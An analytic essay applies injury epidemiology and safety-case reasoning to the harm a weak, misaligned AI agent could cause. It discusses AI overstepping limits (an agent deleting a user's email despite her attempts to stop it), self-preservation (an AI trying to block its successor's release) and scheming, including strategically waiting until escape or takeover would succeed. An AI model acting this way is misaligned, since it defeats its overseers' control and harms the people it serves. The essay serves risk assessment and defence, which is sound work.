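# How Much Harm a Weak but Misaligned AI Agent Can Do

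## The question and the injury model behind it

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools over several steps. It takes an action, such as reading a file, running a command, sending a message or moving money, and uses the result to choose the next one. Much of the writing on AI safety concerns what such agents might do once they are very capable and pursue aims that nobody intended. The question here is whether an agent with a bad objective is harmless if it has little ability, meaning that it cannot carry out a long plan, conceals things badly, and cannot stop anyone from correcting it or switching it off.

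A weak AI agent can still do a lot of harm, because much harm doesn't require a long plan. Weakness does limit schemes that take forty steps in the right order, which will usually fail if the agent loses track of the plan at the tenth. But a single command can delete a company's customer database. Other people did the difficult work years earlier, when they gathered the records into one place and set up an account with permission to erase them. An agent that issues the command contributes almost nothing, yet the company loses as much as it would have lost to an expert saboteur.

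So the answer depends on the surroundings at least as much as on the AI agent. Injury epidemiology, the branch of public health that studies how people get hurt and how to prevent it, had a similar argument in the mid-twentieth century. Most researchers had looked for failings in the people who caused accidents. The field made much more progress once a few of them asked what had struck or burned the victim, how much of it there was, and what had stood between it and the victim. Their model needs some adjustment to fit software, and there are two serious objections to using it for software at all.

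### What the words mean

A weak AI agent has little general ability. Compared with skilled people or the best current models, it is poor at long plans, concealment and resisting correction. The standard rises as models improve, so a model that led the field two years ago may count as weak today. A weak agent may still be competent at some tasks, such as writing a valid database command in a second, even if it cannot keep a plan going for an hour.

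A misaligned AI agent pursues an objective that its developers or operators would not endorse. The objective can be hostile or grand, but it can also be as ordinary as making a test pass regardless of what the agent damages in the process.

A hazard is anything that can do damage once released. In the physical world it is energy, such as the energy in a raised weight or a charged cable. By analogy, it is also data that can be deleted, money that can be moved, or a command that sets a machine going. An affordance is an action that the surroundings make available to the AI agent through a tool, a credential (a password or key that opens another system) or a connection to another network. Affordances belong to the deployment, not the model. A model is equally skilled whether it has read-only access to a calendar or administrator's rights over the payroll, but the actions it can take are different.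 The trigger is the particular action that releases a hazard. A barrier is anything that prevents or slows the release, keeps the hazard away from what it could damage, or limits the damage.

Leverage is the ratio of the harm an AI agent causes to the skill and effort it had to supply. Nobody has good units for skill, and the ratio would seldom be worth calculating, but it is useful for thinking about extreme cases. If harm grows only in proportion to effort, as it does when an agent has to win people over one at a time, a weak agent can do little damage. But the same short command erases a directory whether it holds ten files or ten million, so a weak agent can do almost as much harm this way as a skilled one.

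### Misalignment and mistakes

Software often does harm with no bad objective behind it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) divides the risks of AI into four areas, largely by who, if anyone, has bad intent. The Google DeepMind paper focuses on much more capable systems, but the four areas are meant to apply to AI in general. In misuse, a user instructs the system to do harm. In misalignment, the system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer". In a mistake, the system produces a short run of outputs that directly causes harm, without knowing that they would lead to consequences the developer did not intend. In the paper's example, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line and burns it out because the agent does not know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise among many people, organisations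 and systems, where changing any single one would not have prevented the harm.

Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in a broad sense. They count as misalignment a bias that the model has learned as a sort of instinct, cases where training has convinced the model that a harmful action is good, and harm that the model makes no attempt to hide. They rule out, in a footnote, the narrower reading in which the model must clearly understand what the developer wants and decide to defy it. Under that reading, a weak AI agent could hardly do harm knowingly, and every harm it did would count as a mistake.

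Mistakes and misalignment call for different remedies. Against mistakes, Shah and colleagues recommend more capable AI, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, shields that verify the safety of an action, and deployment in stages. More capability is a sensible remedy for an AI agent that burns out a power line because it does not know the line's condition, but it does not fix an agent that would burn out the line anyway, and could well make things worse. Shah and colleagues also expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, since ordinary safety engineering already makes severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. But by "severe" they mean harm to humanity at large, which is far greater than the harm from a ruined company or a burnt-out power line.

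The damage alone may not show whether an AI agent made a mistake or was misaligned. Suppose an agent frees disk space by deleting records that are still in use. If nothing in its training or instructions enabled it to recognise that they were in use, it made a mistake. If training rewarded a higher free-space figure, and the agent deletes records it can recognise as in use because only that figure counts in its choice, it is misaligned in the broad sense and will tend to do the same whenever it has the chance. The distinction affects how often to expect the harm and whether a correction will last, but not how many records there were to lose.

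### Injury as a transfer of energy

Injury epidemiology is the better guide to the size of a loss. In 1949 the epidemiologist John E. Gordon pointed out that injuries behave in many ways like infections: they come in outbreaks, have seasons and long-term trends, and vary with place and income. Haddon argued in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980) that Gordon then chose the wrong counterparts for the germ, among them a glass-panelled door and a loose board. Neither is necessary for an injury in the way that the parasite is necessary for malaria, since people also fall where there are no loose boards.

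William Haddon, a public-health physician, became the first head of the US government's road-safety bureau in 1966. Many consider him the father of modern injury epidemiology, according to *Injury Prevention, Violence Prevention, and Trauma Care*, a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention history of the field by Sleet, Dahlberg and colleagues. By Haddon's own account, the psychologist James J. Gibson of Cornell reached the central idea before him. Gibson wrote in 1961 that "injuries to a living organism can be produced only by some energy interchange", and he listed the forms of energy as mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical and electrical. Haddon independently reached nearly the same conclusion three months later.

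He had to stretch the idea of energy a little to cover some injuries. Drowning, carbon monoxide and cyanide do harm by interfering with the body's normal exchange of energy rather than by striking or burning, and frostbite comes from a lack of heat. "Energy" therefore included some loosely fitting cases from the start, which is relevant to the objection that a deleted file involves no energy. Epidemiologists call the energy the "agent" of injury, as they call the parasite the agent of malaria. Using "hazard" instead avoids confusion with AI agents.

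Haddon then distinguished the energy from whatever carries it. A live wire carries electricity, a hot rivet carries heat, and a moving car carries mechanical energy. He borrowed terms from the study of infection, calling lifeless carriers vehicles and living ones vectors, so a snake is a vector of its venom as a mosquito is a vector of malaria. Someone who confuses the carrier with what it carries will overlook some of the available measures, because some act on one and some on the other.

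*Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage* (Runyan and Baker, 2009), a commentary on Haddon's work, explains that energy injures the body when it arrives in amounts or at rates the body cannot withstand. Whether someone is hurt therefore depends on the amount of energy, the rate at which it arrives, and the person's threshold for injury. Haddon used astronauts to distinguish these factors. A launch puts a huge amount of mechanical energy into an astronaut's body and a landing takes it out again, both without harm, because the rate stays well below what a healthy adult can withstand. Thresholds also vary between people, so a knock that most would not notice can be dangerous to someone with haemophilia.

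The evidence for this goes back to Hugh De Haven, an Allied pilot in the First World War who survived a serious crash while others died in much milder ones. He kept wondering why, and in 1942 he published an analysis of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. In *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, a paper from the late 1960s, Haddon credits him with a new view of the whole field, that it may be possible to prevent the injury even when nobody can prevent the crash.

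Elementary physics shows how a longer stopping distance can make such falls survivable. Ignoring air resistance, a person who falls a height *h* and stops over a distance *d* slows down at an average of *h*/*d* times the acceleration of gravity. After falling 150 feet, a 70-kilogram person lands at about 67 miles per hour, with about 31 kilojoules of kinetic energy. The average deceleration from that speed is 300 times gravity if the person stops over six inches, but 30 times gravity if they stop over five feet.

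De Haven selected people who had survived, so his cases don't show how likely survival was. *Survival following a vertical free fall from 300 feet*, a case report on a 28-year-old rock climber, cites a later study of 287 fall victims in which nobody who fell eight storeys or more survived. The climber did survive, and the report emphasizes the landing surface and the position of the body at impact. De Haven's cases still show that height alone does not determine the outcome. John Stapp then tested the point on his own body. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (Baker and Haddon, 1974) reports that he went from 632 miles per hour to a standstill in 1.4 seconds, properly strapped in, without permanent injury. That is an average deceleration of about 21 times gravity.

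### Before, during and after

If a crash and an injury are separate events, there are more points at which to intervene. Haddon divided the sequence into three phases. The factors before the crash include drink, worn tyres and badly designed roads. During the crash, injury depends on whether the doors stay shut and what the driver's chest hits. Afterwards, the outcome depends heavily on the ambulance. Baker and Haddon compare this with polio. Before there was a vaccine, parents kept children away from swimming pools during epidemics, which is a first-phase measure. Vaccination belongs to the second phase, since the child is still exposed to the virus but is not paralysed. Treatment and rehabilitation belong to the third.

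Crossing the phases with the things that can contribute to an injury gives a grid, the Haddon matrix. Haddon filled one in for a factory machine that might catch a worker's hand:

| Phase | The worker | The machine | The surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the event | Make workers better at avoiding injury | Shield the moving parts | Supervise better |
| During the event | Do not hire people who injure easily | Shut-off and alarm that work by themselves if the machine catches someone | Alarms that others can set off |
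| After the event | Teach workers how to respond when hurt | A release that frees a trapped hand | Emergency care and rehabilitation |

The grid is useful for showing which of its nine boxes are empty, not for ranking them. In road safety, the whole middle row had been nearly empty for decades. Some people defended this gap by saying that crashes were too rare to design for, but a crash that is very unlikely on any one trip can still be common over the lifetimes of cars. Haddon replied with an estimate, first made with James Goddard in 1961, that at least one car in five would at some point be in a crash that injured someone inside it, and about one in thirty would hit a pedestrian hard enough to injure or kill.

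Measures in the middle row were effective. Haddon cites preliminary research in which energy-absorbing steering columns cut driver deaths and injuries by 70 to 80 per cent. Sleet and colleagues estimate that US vehicle standards that grew out of his approach saved 328,551 lives between 1960 and 2002. No such estimate can be that precise, but even a much lower number would show that the approach was effective.

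Baker and Haddon also concluded that the importance of a cause should not decide where to intervene. Half or more of the drivers who died in crashes they had apparently started had been drinking, but the best measure was not necessarily one aimed at drinkers. An airbag or a good guardrail works whether the crash begins with a drunk driver, a novice, a burst tyre or an icy road. Their list also includes suicidal drivers, who meant to crash. This may be the paper's most useful point for someone worried about AI agents, because some barriers work whatever the reason for the release, and where one exists, it is much less important to tell misalignment from mistakes.

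### Where the AI agent fits

It is easy to repeat Gordon's error by treating an AI agent as the germ. Haddon's test was whether the injury could happen without the factor in question. The AI agent fails this test, because a company can also lose its customer records to a tired administrator, a faulty script or a fire. The necessary factor is the store of records that someone can destroy, since a company can't lose records it never kept. The AI agent corresponds to the loose board, or at most to the mosquito.

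An AI agent can play either of two roles in the injury model. It can trigger a hazard, releasing it in place with a single action, such as a command that wipes a disk or opens a valve. An assessor concerned about triggers will look at which actions the agent can take. The agent can also be a carrier, moving something from where it is harmless to where it is harmful, such as a confidential file into a public folder. In that case, the assessor will look at what the agent can access and where it can put it.

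The hazard usually exists before anyone installs an AI agent nearby, because people have already put money in an account or pressurised a pipe for good reasons. A weak AI agent is at a real disadvantage in creating a hazard from scratch, which takes skill and time, but releasing an existing one can take very little of either. Weakness therefore offers less protection than it seems to. The distinction between creating and releasing hazards is not always clear, since an AI agent that writes software can create a new hazard by leaving behind a faulty program, and may do so precisely because it is not very good.

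Amount, rate and threshold carry over fairly well to AI agents. The amount is whatever the agent's credentials cover, the rate is how much is lost before anyone notices, and the threshold is what the owner can lose and still recover. Suppose an AI agent deletes the same database at two firms, and only one has a copy from the night before. That firm loses a day's work, while the other may lose its business. The harm depends on the firm's ability to recover, just as the injury from De Haven's fall depended on the landing.

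Slow transfers of energy are easier on the body than fast ones, as the astronauts show, but only up to a point. Haddon and Baker observed that a large mechanical force injures the spine at once, while smaller forces over many years produce what doctors call disc disease. Small wrong payments can add up in much the same way, and they may go unnoticed because they do so slowly.

The phases of the injury model also apply to AI agents. Shah and colleagues describe two lines of defence against misalignment. The first, training a model not to pursue misaligned goals, belongs before the event. The second is a set of measures around the model, such as monitoring and access control, meant to limit harm even if the training has failed. Some of these measures act during the event. Copies of data, reversible payments and a person who knows how to restore service belong to the last phase. None of these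 depends on how clever the AI agent is, though a clever one might get round some of them.

### Losses without energy

A critic can fairly call this model a metaphor, since a company that loses its records isn't struck or burned, and fraud doesn't transfer a dangerous quantity of anything. A rival school of safety engineering explains software accidents without using energy at all. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies to AI the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety who treats accidents as failures of control. She defines a "hazard" as a state of the whole system that, together with the worst conditions around it, will lead to a loss, whereas Haddon uses the word for the thing that does the damage.

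On this view, a controller, human or automatic, needs a goal that includes the safety limits, the means to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. Accidents often happen when the controller's model no longer matches the process. The controller then takes an unsafe action, omits a necessary one, acts at the wrong moment, or stops too early or too late. Leveson also objects to explaining accidents as chains of events, because investigators who follow a chain tend to stop at a broken part or a careless operator and overlook the organisation around both.

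Dobbe gives two cases that test the objection well. In 2016 a Tesla in Autopilot mode drove into a truck crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. US investigators found driver error, but also found that the design had let drivers disengage for long stretches and that the system could not recognise a crossing truck. The two schools hardly compete here, since the car's speed and its collision with the side of the truck explain the death, while the failure of control explains why neither the driver nor the system braked.

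The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is harder for Haddon's model to explain. Officials used an automated risk classification and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families went deep into debt and had to sell their homes, and there were suicides. The harm came from thousands of decisions, each with some official authority behind it, rather than from a single release of something stored, and the system had no means of detecting what it was doing to people. Dobbe's diagnosis, that the system had no model of its effects on the families and no safeguard against a wrong classification, explains the harm better. One could reasonably call the state's power to reclaim money the hazard, but that label explains little.

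Haddon had an answer to part of this. By 1980 he had dropped the restriction to energy and claimed that his ten general strategies for reducing damage cover harm to any structure or system, living or not, from any hazard in its environment. His examples include oil spills and asbestos. He also said that the analysis concerns ways to reduce damage rather than causes. Those ways often work even when the cause is unknown. Pasteurising milk, for example, protects people from germs that nobody has identified. This somewhat weakens the complaint about chains of events. Looking back more than 35 years later, Runyan and Baker thought the scheme useful for almost any public health problem.

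The wider model has no common unit of measurement like the one for energy, though, because it covers harms as different as deleted records, stolen money and leaked secrets. Researchers like Stapp can measure the body's thresholds for injury, but a firm's threshold depends on its backups, insurance and cash. An assessor has to work out each of these separately. Haddon himself called the scheme an aid to thinking and said that it supplied no formula for particular cases.

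The energy model is probably more useful where one action could release or destroy a store of something dangerous or valuable, and Leveson's questions where harm emerges from the ordinary running of an institution. In the first kind of case, the energy model fits closely and helps estimate the size of the loss, which an analysis of control does not do by itself. *From monocausality to systems thinking* takes a similar view of sports injuries, proposing a systems approach that can complement the older causal models. The two approaches can also be combined. When an AI agent can delete the only copy of a database, the system is in a hazardous state in Leveson's sense because it contains a hazard in Haddon's sense.

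### A hazard that can search

The other, deeper objection is that an AI agent with a bad objective might look for weaknesses in the barriers meant to stop it. An engineer designing a guardrail needs to know how heavy cars are and how fast they go, but doesn't have to plan for a car that searches the rail for a loose bolt. A barrier that has held against a thousand accidents may fail against the first opponent who examines it. Shah and colleagues make the same distinction. They identify the complexity of the real world as the main driver of risk from mistakes, and the fact that the AI is an adversary as the main driver of risk from misalignment.

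Injury epidemiology also dealt with animals and people as sources of harm. Haddon first set out his strategies in a short 1970 paper titled "On the Escape of Tigers", and a tiger will walk along a fence until it finds a hole. In the 1980 paper, he lists floods and invaders together as reasons to evacuate whole populations, and he extends the strategies to whalers and to regimes that wage war. Sleet and colleagues describe how the Centers for Disease Control set up a branch for the epidemiology of violence in 1983 and used the field's methods to investigate a series of child murders in Atlanta. *Applying the Haddon Matrix to Frontline Care Preparedness and Response* uses the grid for medical care in asymmetric warfare, where an enemy causes the injuries.

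These precedents show that the categories still apply to a purposeful opponent, because there is still an amount to reduce, a distance to keep and a wound to treat. They do not show that a barrier will hold as well against someone who studies it as against something that merely runs into it. A tiger can find a hole in a fence, but it cannot read the maintenance log to learn which panel is due for replacement. The objection therefore stands for a capable AI agent, and the assessor has to borrow from computer security, as Shah and colleagues do when they treat the AI system as an untrusted insider.

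The injury model is most reliable for weak AI agents, which is the main reason for using it here. The objection that an agent may behave more like a burglar than a car has much less force when the agent is weak, because a weak agent is bad at finding gaps that nobody has noticed and getting through them without raising the alarm.

That conclusion has limits. Some gaps need no search because the AI agent's ordinary work leads straight to them. If its job is to tidy a database, for example, it may already have access to the command that empties it. An agent that can easily try again may also find by chance a gap it could never have worked out. The conclusion also depends on someone's judgement that the agent is weak. If that judgement is wrong, the barriers may have been planned for an agent that can't search well for gaps when the actual agent can, which is a good reason to prefer barriers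 that would hold against both.

### The order of an assessment

Someone deciding whether a deployment is acceptable can go through the parts of the injury model in turn, starting with whether the agent's weakness protects against the particular harm being considered. Relying on that weakness is an inability argument, which claims that a system is safe because it cannot cause the harm. Such arguments hold for only some harms.

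Where the argument fails, the assessor first lists what the AI agent can reach, directly or through one further connection, because nobody can tell which actions are dangerous without knowing what they act on. The assessor then looks for single actions that would release a large harm, and after that for small actions that would add up. Tests of the agent's behavior come afterward, because a useful test puts a harmful action within the agent's reach, and the tester has to know which action to offer.

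The assessor next estimates the size of the loss. It depends on how much one release can set free and on coupling, which is how directly and quickly an effect in one part of a system passes to other parts. This estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so the assessor checks it against recorded incidents before relying on it. Finally, the assessor chooses barriers, using Haddon's ten strategies as a checklist and favoring, as Haddon did, passive protection, which works without anyone having to act at the time.

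## Deciding whether weakness can count as a safeguard

Some AI developers have begun to cite weakness as a formal reason for thinking a model safe. They do this in safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an early safety case for a widely used model. It relies on an inability argument: the model poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. This approach is attractive because nobody has to prove that an AI agent has a good objective if it can't cause serious harm anyway.

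### The argument in premises

Reduced to its parts, the argument has three premises:

1. Causing a particular harm takes certain abilities.
2. Tests show that the AI agent lacks at least one of them.
3. Nothing in the deployment will make up for the missing ability.

If all three premises are true, the AI agent cannot cause the harm. People often leave the last premise unstated, and for a weak AI agent it is probably the most likely to be false.

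*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) explains inability arguments with the example of a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who can't walk yet. In a control argument, the robber is in jail, and in a trustworthiness argument, the robber doesn't steal. An inability argument in this strict sense has to hold in any realistic setting, even if the developer published the model and removed every restriction. An argument that relies on a restriction is a control argument, and someone has to check that the restriction works.

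Clymer and colleagues also describe how a developer would support the claim. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, lists ways the model or its users could cause the unacceptable outcome. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are harmless tasks that any model capable of causing the outcome should also be able to do. For example, to test whether an AI system could support itself on the internet, the team might ask it to open an account on a site that pays for small online jobs. The developer trains the model on human demonstrations of the proxy tasks and checks that it still fails them. The developer must also argue that the model won't pick up the ability during deployment, and that the red team is about as inventive as the people and systems it stands in for.

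Showing that a model has an ability is much easier than showing that it lacks one. A single success proves the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers wrote a poor prompt or demonstrated the wrong method, or that the model was hiding what it could do. Clymer and colleagues therefore ask for a margin of safety, which requires the model to fail much easier versions of the task too. They think inability arguments are practical now and can be strong enough to support a safety case alone, but expect them to stop working as models improve, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

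*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) counts a model's trained refusals among the intrinsic limits that can support a claim of incapability. This is a mistake for an assessor worried about misalignment, because a model that refuses to do something may still be able to do it. A refusal is evidence about how the model tends to behave, which is what the assessor is unsure of.

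### Where weakness protects and where it doesn't

A simple calculation shows how much weakness protects against long plans. Suppose an AI agent gets each step of a plan right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and one failure ruins the plan. A plan of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *p* to the power *n*. At 90 per cent per step, a plan of forty steps succeeds about 1.5 per cent of the time. Real agents can sometimes notice a failed step and repeat it, so the true figure may be higher, but a weak agent is still unlikely to complete a long plan.

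By the same formula, the protection can disappear quickly. If the success rate per step rises from 90 to 99 per cent, the forty-step plan succeeds 67 per cent of the time, about 45 times as often as before. An inability argument about a long plan could therefore be sound for one model and badly wrong for its successor. For a one-step plan, the same improvement raises the chance of success only from 90 to 99 per cent, so the weak model was already nearly as dangerous as the strong one.

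An AI agent's poor concealment protects people when the harm takes a long time and they would stop it if they saw it. Hiding something from operators for months requires a consistent story, and a weak agent will probably contradict itself. Poor concealment doesn't prevent harm that is complete before anyone looks, because the agent doesn't need to hide it.

Likewise, an AI agent's inability to resist shutdown is a safeguard only if the damage takes longer than the shutdown. Suppose staff need ten minutes to notice a problem and cut off the agent's access. To do damage that takes three weeks, the agent would have to prevent them from doing so, which a weak agent can't. But if the damage takes ten seconds, it will be done before staff can act, however easily they can switch the agent off.

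The inability argument fails when the harm needs only one action that the AI agent is permitted to take. The agent only needs to be able to issue the command, which its job already requires, so no test can show that it lacks the ability. In the diamond analogy, an infant who can't carry out a burglary can still drop the diamond down a drain if someone leaves it in the infant's hand.

An assessor has to name the harm and the setting before judging whether an AI agent is too weak to be dangerous. An agent that can't run a secret campaign against its employer may still be able to delete all the data in the database it manages.

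### How an inability case fared outside the laboratory

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a scheming inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A scheming model covertly pursues objectives that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that, to cause severe harm, such a model would need stealth at the level of the most skilled people and at least a basic awareness of its own situation. Tests on proxy tasks indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short. However, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that DeepMind had not shown that such stealth was necessary, because privileged access and a failure of ordinary controls have led to severe harm without it.

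Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, then asked whether a customer could rely on DeepMind's case. They imagined a company, RobotCorp, that wanted a Gemini coding agent to write software for its robots, which work alongside people. RobotCorp would accept only a very low risk of physical harm and only losses below $10 million. DeepMind's case covered severe harm, which the reviewers took to mean losses above $1 billion. It also covered only Google's internal use of the model and assumed Google's own oversight.

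Because of that assumption, Barrett and colleagues suggested that the inability case was really a control case. Some of the safety had come from the oversight that made the claim plausible (the "jail," in Clymer's terms), and a customer who buys the model doesn't get that oversight.

The team also collected reasons to doubt the argument when it stands alone. An AI agent may act faster than its overseers can respond, even if it is bad at hiding. It may succeed by trial and error at tasks that a person would need to understand. The tools, memory and accumulated context of a real deployment may add abilities that the tested model did not have. Barrett and colleagues judged that many of the doubts they collected would defeat an argument based only on inability but would be less serious for a case that relied mainly on controls. They favoured removing the inability part altogether. They also changed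 the decision under review from whether RobotCorp should deploy the coding agent to whether it should invest in more controls and evidence.

A small team did this exercise on paper over twelve weeks, with an imaginary company and no working controls, so it can't show how well the alternative would perform. It does show that little of an inability case may remain once someone else has the model. Even the revised claim applied for only three months, and a model update would have required a new assessment.

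Barrett and colleagues say that an inability case that assumed nothing about oversight would be very useful to customers. They doubt anyone can still write one for the most capable models, citing the stealth and situational awareness that an OpenAI agent showed in a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The argument is therefore still most plausible for weak models, as long as the harm in question requires skill.

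### Capability and power

Tests of ability can't settle whether weakness is a safeguard, partly because ability is only one source of power. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) define power as the ability to modify one's environment and separate it from capability. They accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep growing, and they propose stopping capable systems from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe, rather than relying on making powerful systems harmless. Kapoor added in a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even a capable system's real-world power depends on the choices of people and institutions.

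This is more reassuring about very capable AI than about weak AI, because institutions can also choose to give a great deal of power to a system with little capability. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, observes that if intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin's reach came largely from his position at the head of a state, just as an AI agent's reach comes largely from its credentials.

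Narayanan and Kapoor answer that organisations don't give a system access to consequential decisions until it has performed reliably where less is at stake. They imagine someone telling a robot to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might break traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important.

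That filter probably catches many bad AI agents, particularly those that misbehave often. It will catch fewer of those whose harmful action seldom comes up in minor work. It also depends on people starting with minor work. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (Kendiukhov, 2026) describes a specialist who did not. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.) The director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs connected an AI agent called OpenClaw to her real email. It began deleting messages despite her attempts to stop it, and it had done some damage by the time she ran to her computer and halted it by hand.

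*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that they understate AI's impact but grants that they make good points about its slow spread, especially in safety-critical fields. Those points are weaker outside such fields. Hospitals and airlines have regulators who insist on trials, but a company that gives an AI agent access to its customer records may have nobody requiring them.

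Narayanan and Kapoor make one important exception. They allow that if an AI agent controlled almost every consumer device, its misbehaviour might cause catastrophically widespread data loss. They regard this mainly as a problem of concentrated power, and that seems right. The agent might need very little skill to cause such a loss, because its maker would already have put it on all the devices.

### Different meanings of "weak" and "dangerous"

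Much of the debate about early AI concerns systems more capable than the weak ones discussed here. Sceptics of an early takeover have in mind the first systems slightly smarter than people. They argue that these systems would still need humans to maintain the power supply and data centres, would lose a physical conflict, and could be switched off if caught. An AI with any sense of its own interests would therefore have little reason to attack.

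The sceptics' opponents reply that an AI without robots could still pay or persuade people to act for it. They add that a company might rely on its AI for so much work that it would hesitate to shut the AI down. But these replies depend on AI agents being about as able as skilled people and often running without supervision. If an AI agent can't keep a plan going for an hour, the sceptics are clearly right that it won't defeat humanity in a conflict.

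*Weak AGIs Kill Us First aka. Deadly pre-Superintelligence*, an essay by yrimon, accepts an inability argument, although its title seems to suggest otherwise. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) The essay calls the AI of its own time "not yet threatening", partly because that AI was bad at long and complicated tasks. It also argues that researchers set the bar for dangerous AI too high when they think only of superintelligence, since a lesser system might do fatal harm first. But the lesser system would still have to pass some demanding milestones. It must pursue the same goal across its many running copies, get away with serious actions against people's wishes, and know how to build a better version of itself that keeps its goals.

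Kendiukhov asks whether a moderately intelligent AI could do catastrophic harm to a civilisation that responds badly. In most stories of AI takeover, the civilisation is fairly competent, so the AI has to be brilliant to win. Kendiukhov imagines companies that leave out a safety technique because it adds 2 per cent to costs, officials who order a laboratory to turn off its safety measures, and people who openly help an AI that is visibly misaligned.

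The AIs in these scenarios are slightly above human level in the fields that matter, so the post doesn't show that weak ones could do the same. But its reasoning also applies to weak AIs, because an attacker needs less skill against a worse defence, and can need almost none if the defence is bad enough. We can't tell from a list of embarrassing episodes whether real institutions are as bad as Kendiukhov thinks, because nobody compiles the occasions on which someone noticed a problem and fixed it.

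People could also cause a catastrophe by supplying the planning that an AI lacks. The people who directed Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, provided its goals and strategy. An operation can therefore involve planning even if the AI in it does none. But directing an AI system to do harm is misuse, and the argument usually assumes that the system is highly capable at the tasks it receives, so it adds little to the case that weak, misaligned AI agents are dangerous.

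*Slopworld 2035*, a fictional scenario with an accompanying analysis, comes closest to describing AI that is weak in the ordinary sense. In the scenario, AI that is "dumber than us" disempowers and destroys humanity because people overrate it and hand things over to it.

| Argument | The AI it has in mind | The harm at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics of early takeover | Slightly smarter than people, without capable robots | Extinction or defeat in a conflict |
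| yrimon | Short of superintelligence, but able to evade detection | Extinction before superintelligence arrives |
| Kendiukhov | Slightly above human level in relevant fields | Defeat of a badly run civilisation |
| *Slopworld 2035* | Less able than people, and overrated by them | Gradual disempowerment, then destruction |

All four arguments concern the fate of humanity. Someone deciding whether to give an AI agent access to a company's systems mostly has to consider smaller losses, and the sceptical argument doesn't rule those out. A person can consistently believe that early AI can't take over the world and that a large automated project could go wrong and cause a local disaster, as long as "safe" means safe from extinction, not free of large-scale damage.

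A commenter on Kendiukhov's post makes a similar distinction. The commenter argues that if superintelligence is ruled out, a disaster that kills everyone becomes much less likely, but a huge range of disasters could still disrupt chip factories and research laboratories while leaving survivors. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish catastrophic misalignment from everyday misalignment. They call the catastrophic kind a speculative risk, meaning one whose true probability might be zero, but treat everyday misalignment, such as a chatbot's toxic outputs, as something that already happens.

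Most of what a weak AI agent could plausibly do probably falls between ordinary nuisance and catastrophe. A loss of $50 million, for example, falls between RobotCorp's limit of $10 million and the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion. It would be five times what RobotCorp could accept, but it would not contradict DeepMind's claim about severe harm. Two people could therefore agree on what happened and still disagree about whether the AI agent was "dangerous".

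### Whether weak AI agents would give warning

Some people take comfort in the idea that a misaligned AI too weak to succeed might at least fail in public. An AI near human level with an objective that people would oppose probably can't achieve it, but it may have reason to try. Its developers may retire it soon, and the models that replace it are unlikely to share its objective, so a small chance of success now could be better than none later. If that reasoning is right, people should see clumsy attempts while they can still defeat them.

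yrimon describes a more specific sign. An AI that can't ensure that its successor will share its goals has as much to fear from the successor as people do, and might make a desperate attempt to prevent its release. It might, for example, urge all its users to contact their politicians. yrimon calls this a fire alarm, because it would mean that the current AI feared the next one. A reader of the essay doubted this, thinking that an AI assistant trained on one task at a time might well help to build its successor without being sure that its own goals would survive.

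A stronger objection to the whole idea is that an AI able to work out its chances might see that a failed attempt would only get it removed, and wait until success was likely. If later models shared its objective, it would have even less reason to hurry. Developers might be able to keep models from sharing an objective by varying how they build them, though whether modest changes would be enough is a guess.

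The case for early attempts and the case for waiting both assume an AI that weighs its prospects now against its prospects later. A weak AI agent is unlikely to do this well, if at all. It is more likely to take the bad action when its work happens to lead there, and to be caught because it hides things badly. Weak AI agents may therefore give more warning than the strategic argument suggests, and experiments that compare models can test this.

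The warning may come too late for whoever receives it, though. People may catch an AI agent at the fifth step of a harm that takes forty, and lose very little. But if a single action is enough to cause the harm, a company may not notice any trouble until it has already lost its data, although other companies may learn from the loss.

People may also disagree about what the warning means. The damage alone may not show whether the agent was misaligned or made a mistake, so the owner can choose the more comfortable explanation. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* pays particular attention to ambiguous cases like this. It argues that the old assumption in AI safety writing that disaster would come with no meaningful warning now looks weaker, but that almost nobody is working out what to do when a warning arrives.

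Others doubt that warnings would change much. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* sets out criteria for a useful warning, such as being likely to happen and coming early enough for people to react. It applies them to AI-caused pandemics, military uses and cyberattacks on infrastructure, and concludes that there may well be no warning that produces an adequate response. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* describes what investigators of industrial accidents call the normalisation of deviance. When nothing terrible immediately follows small failures, people with an incentive to carry on conclude that the failures are harmless, and the warnings become obvious only in the report on the eventual disaster.

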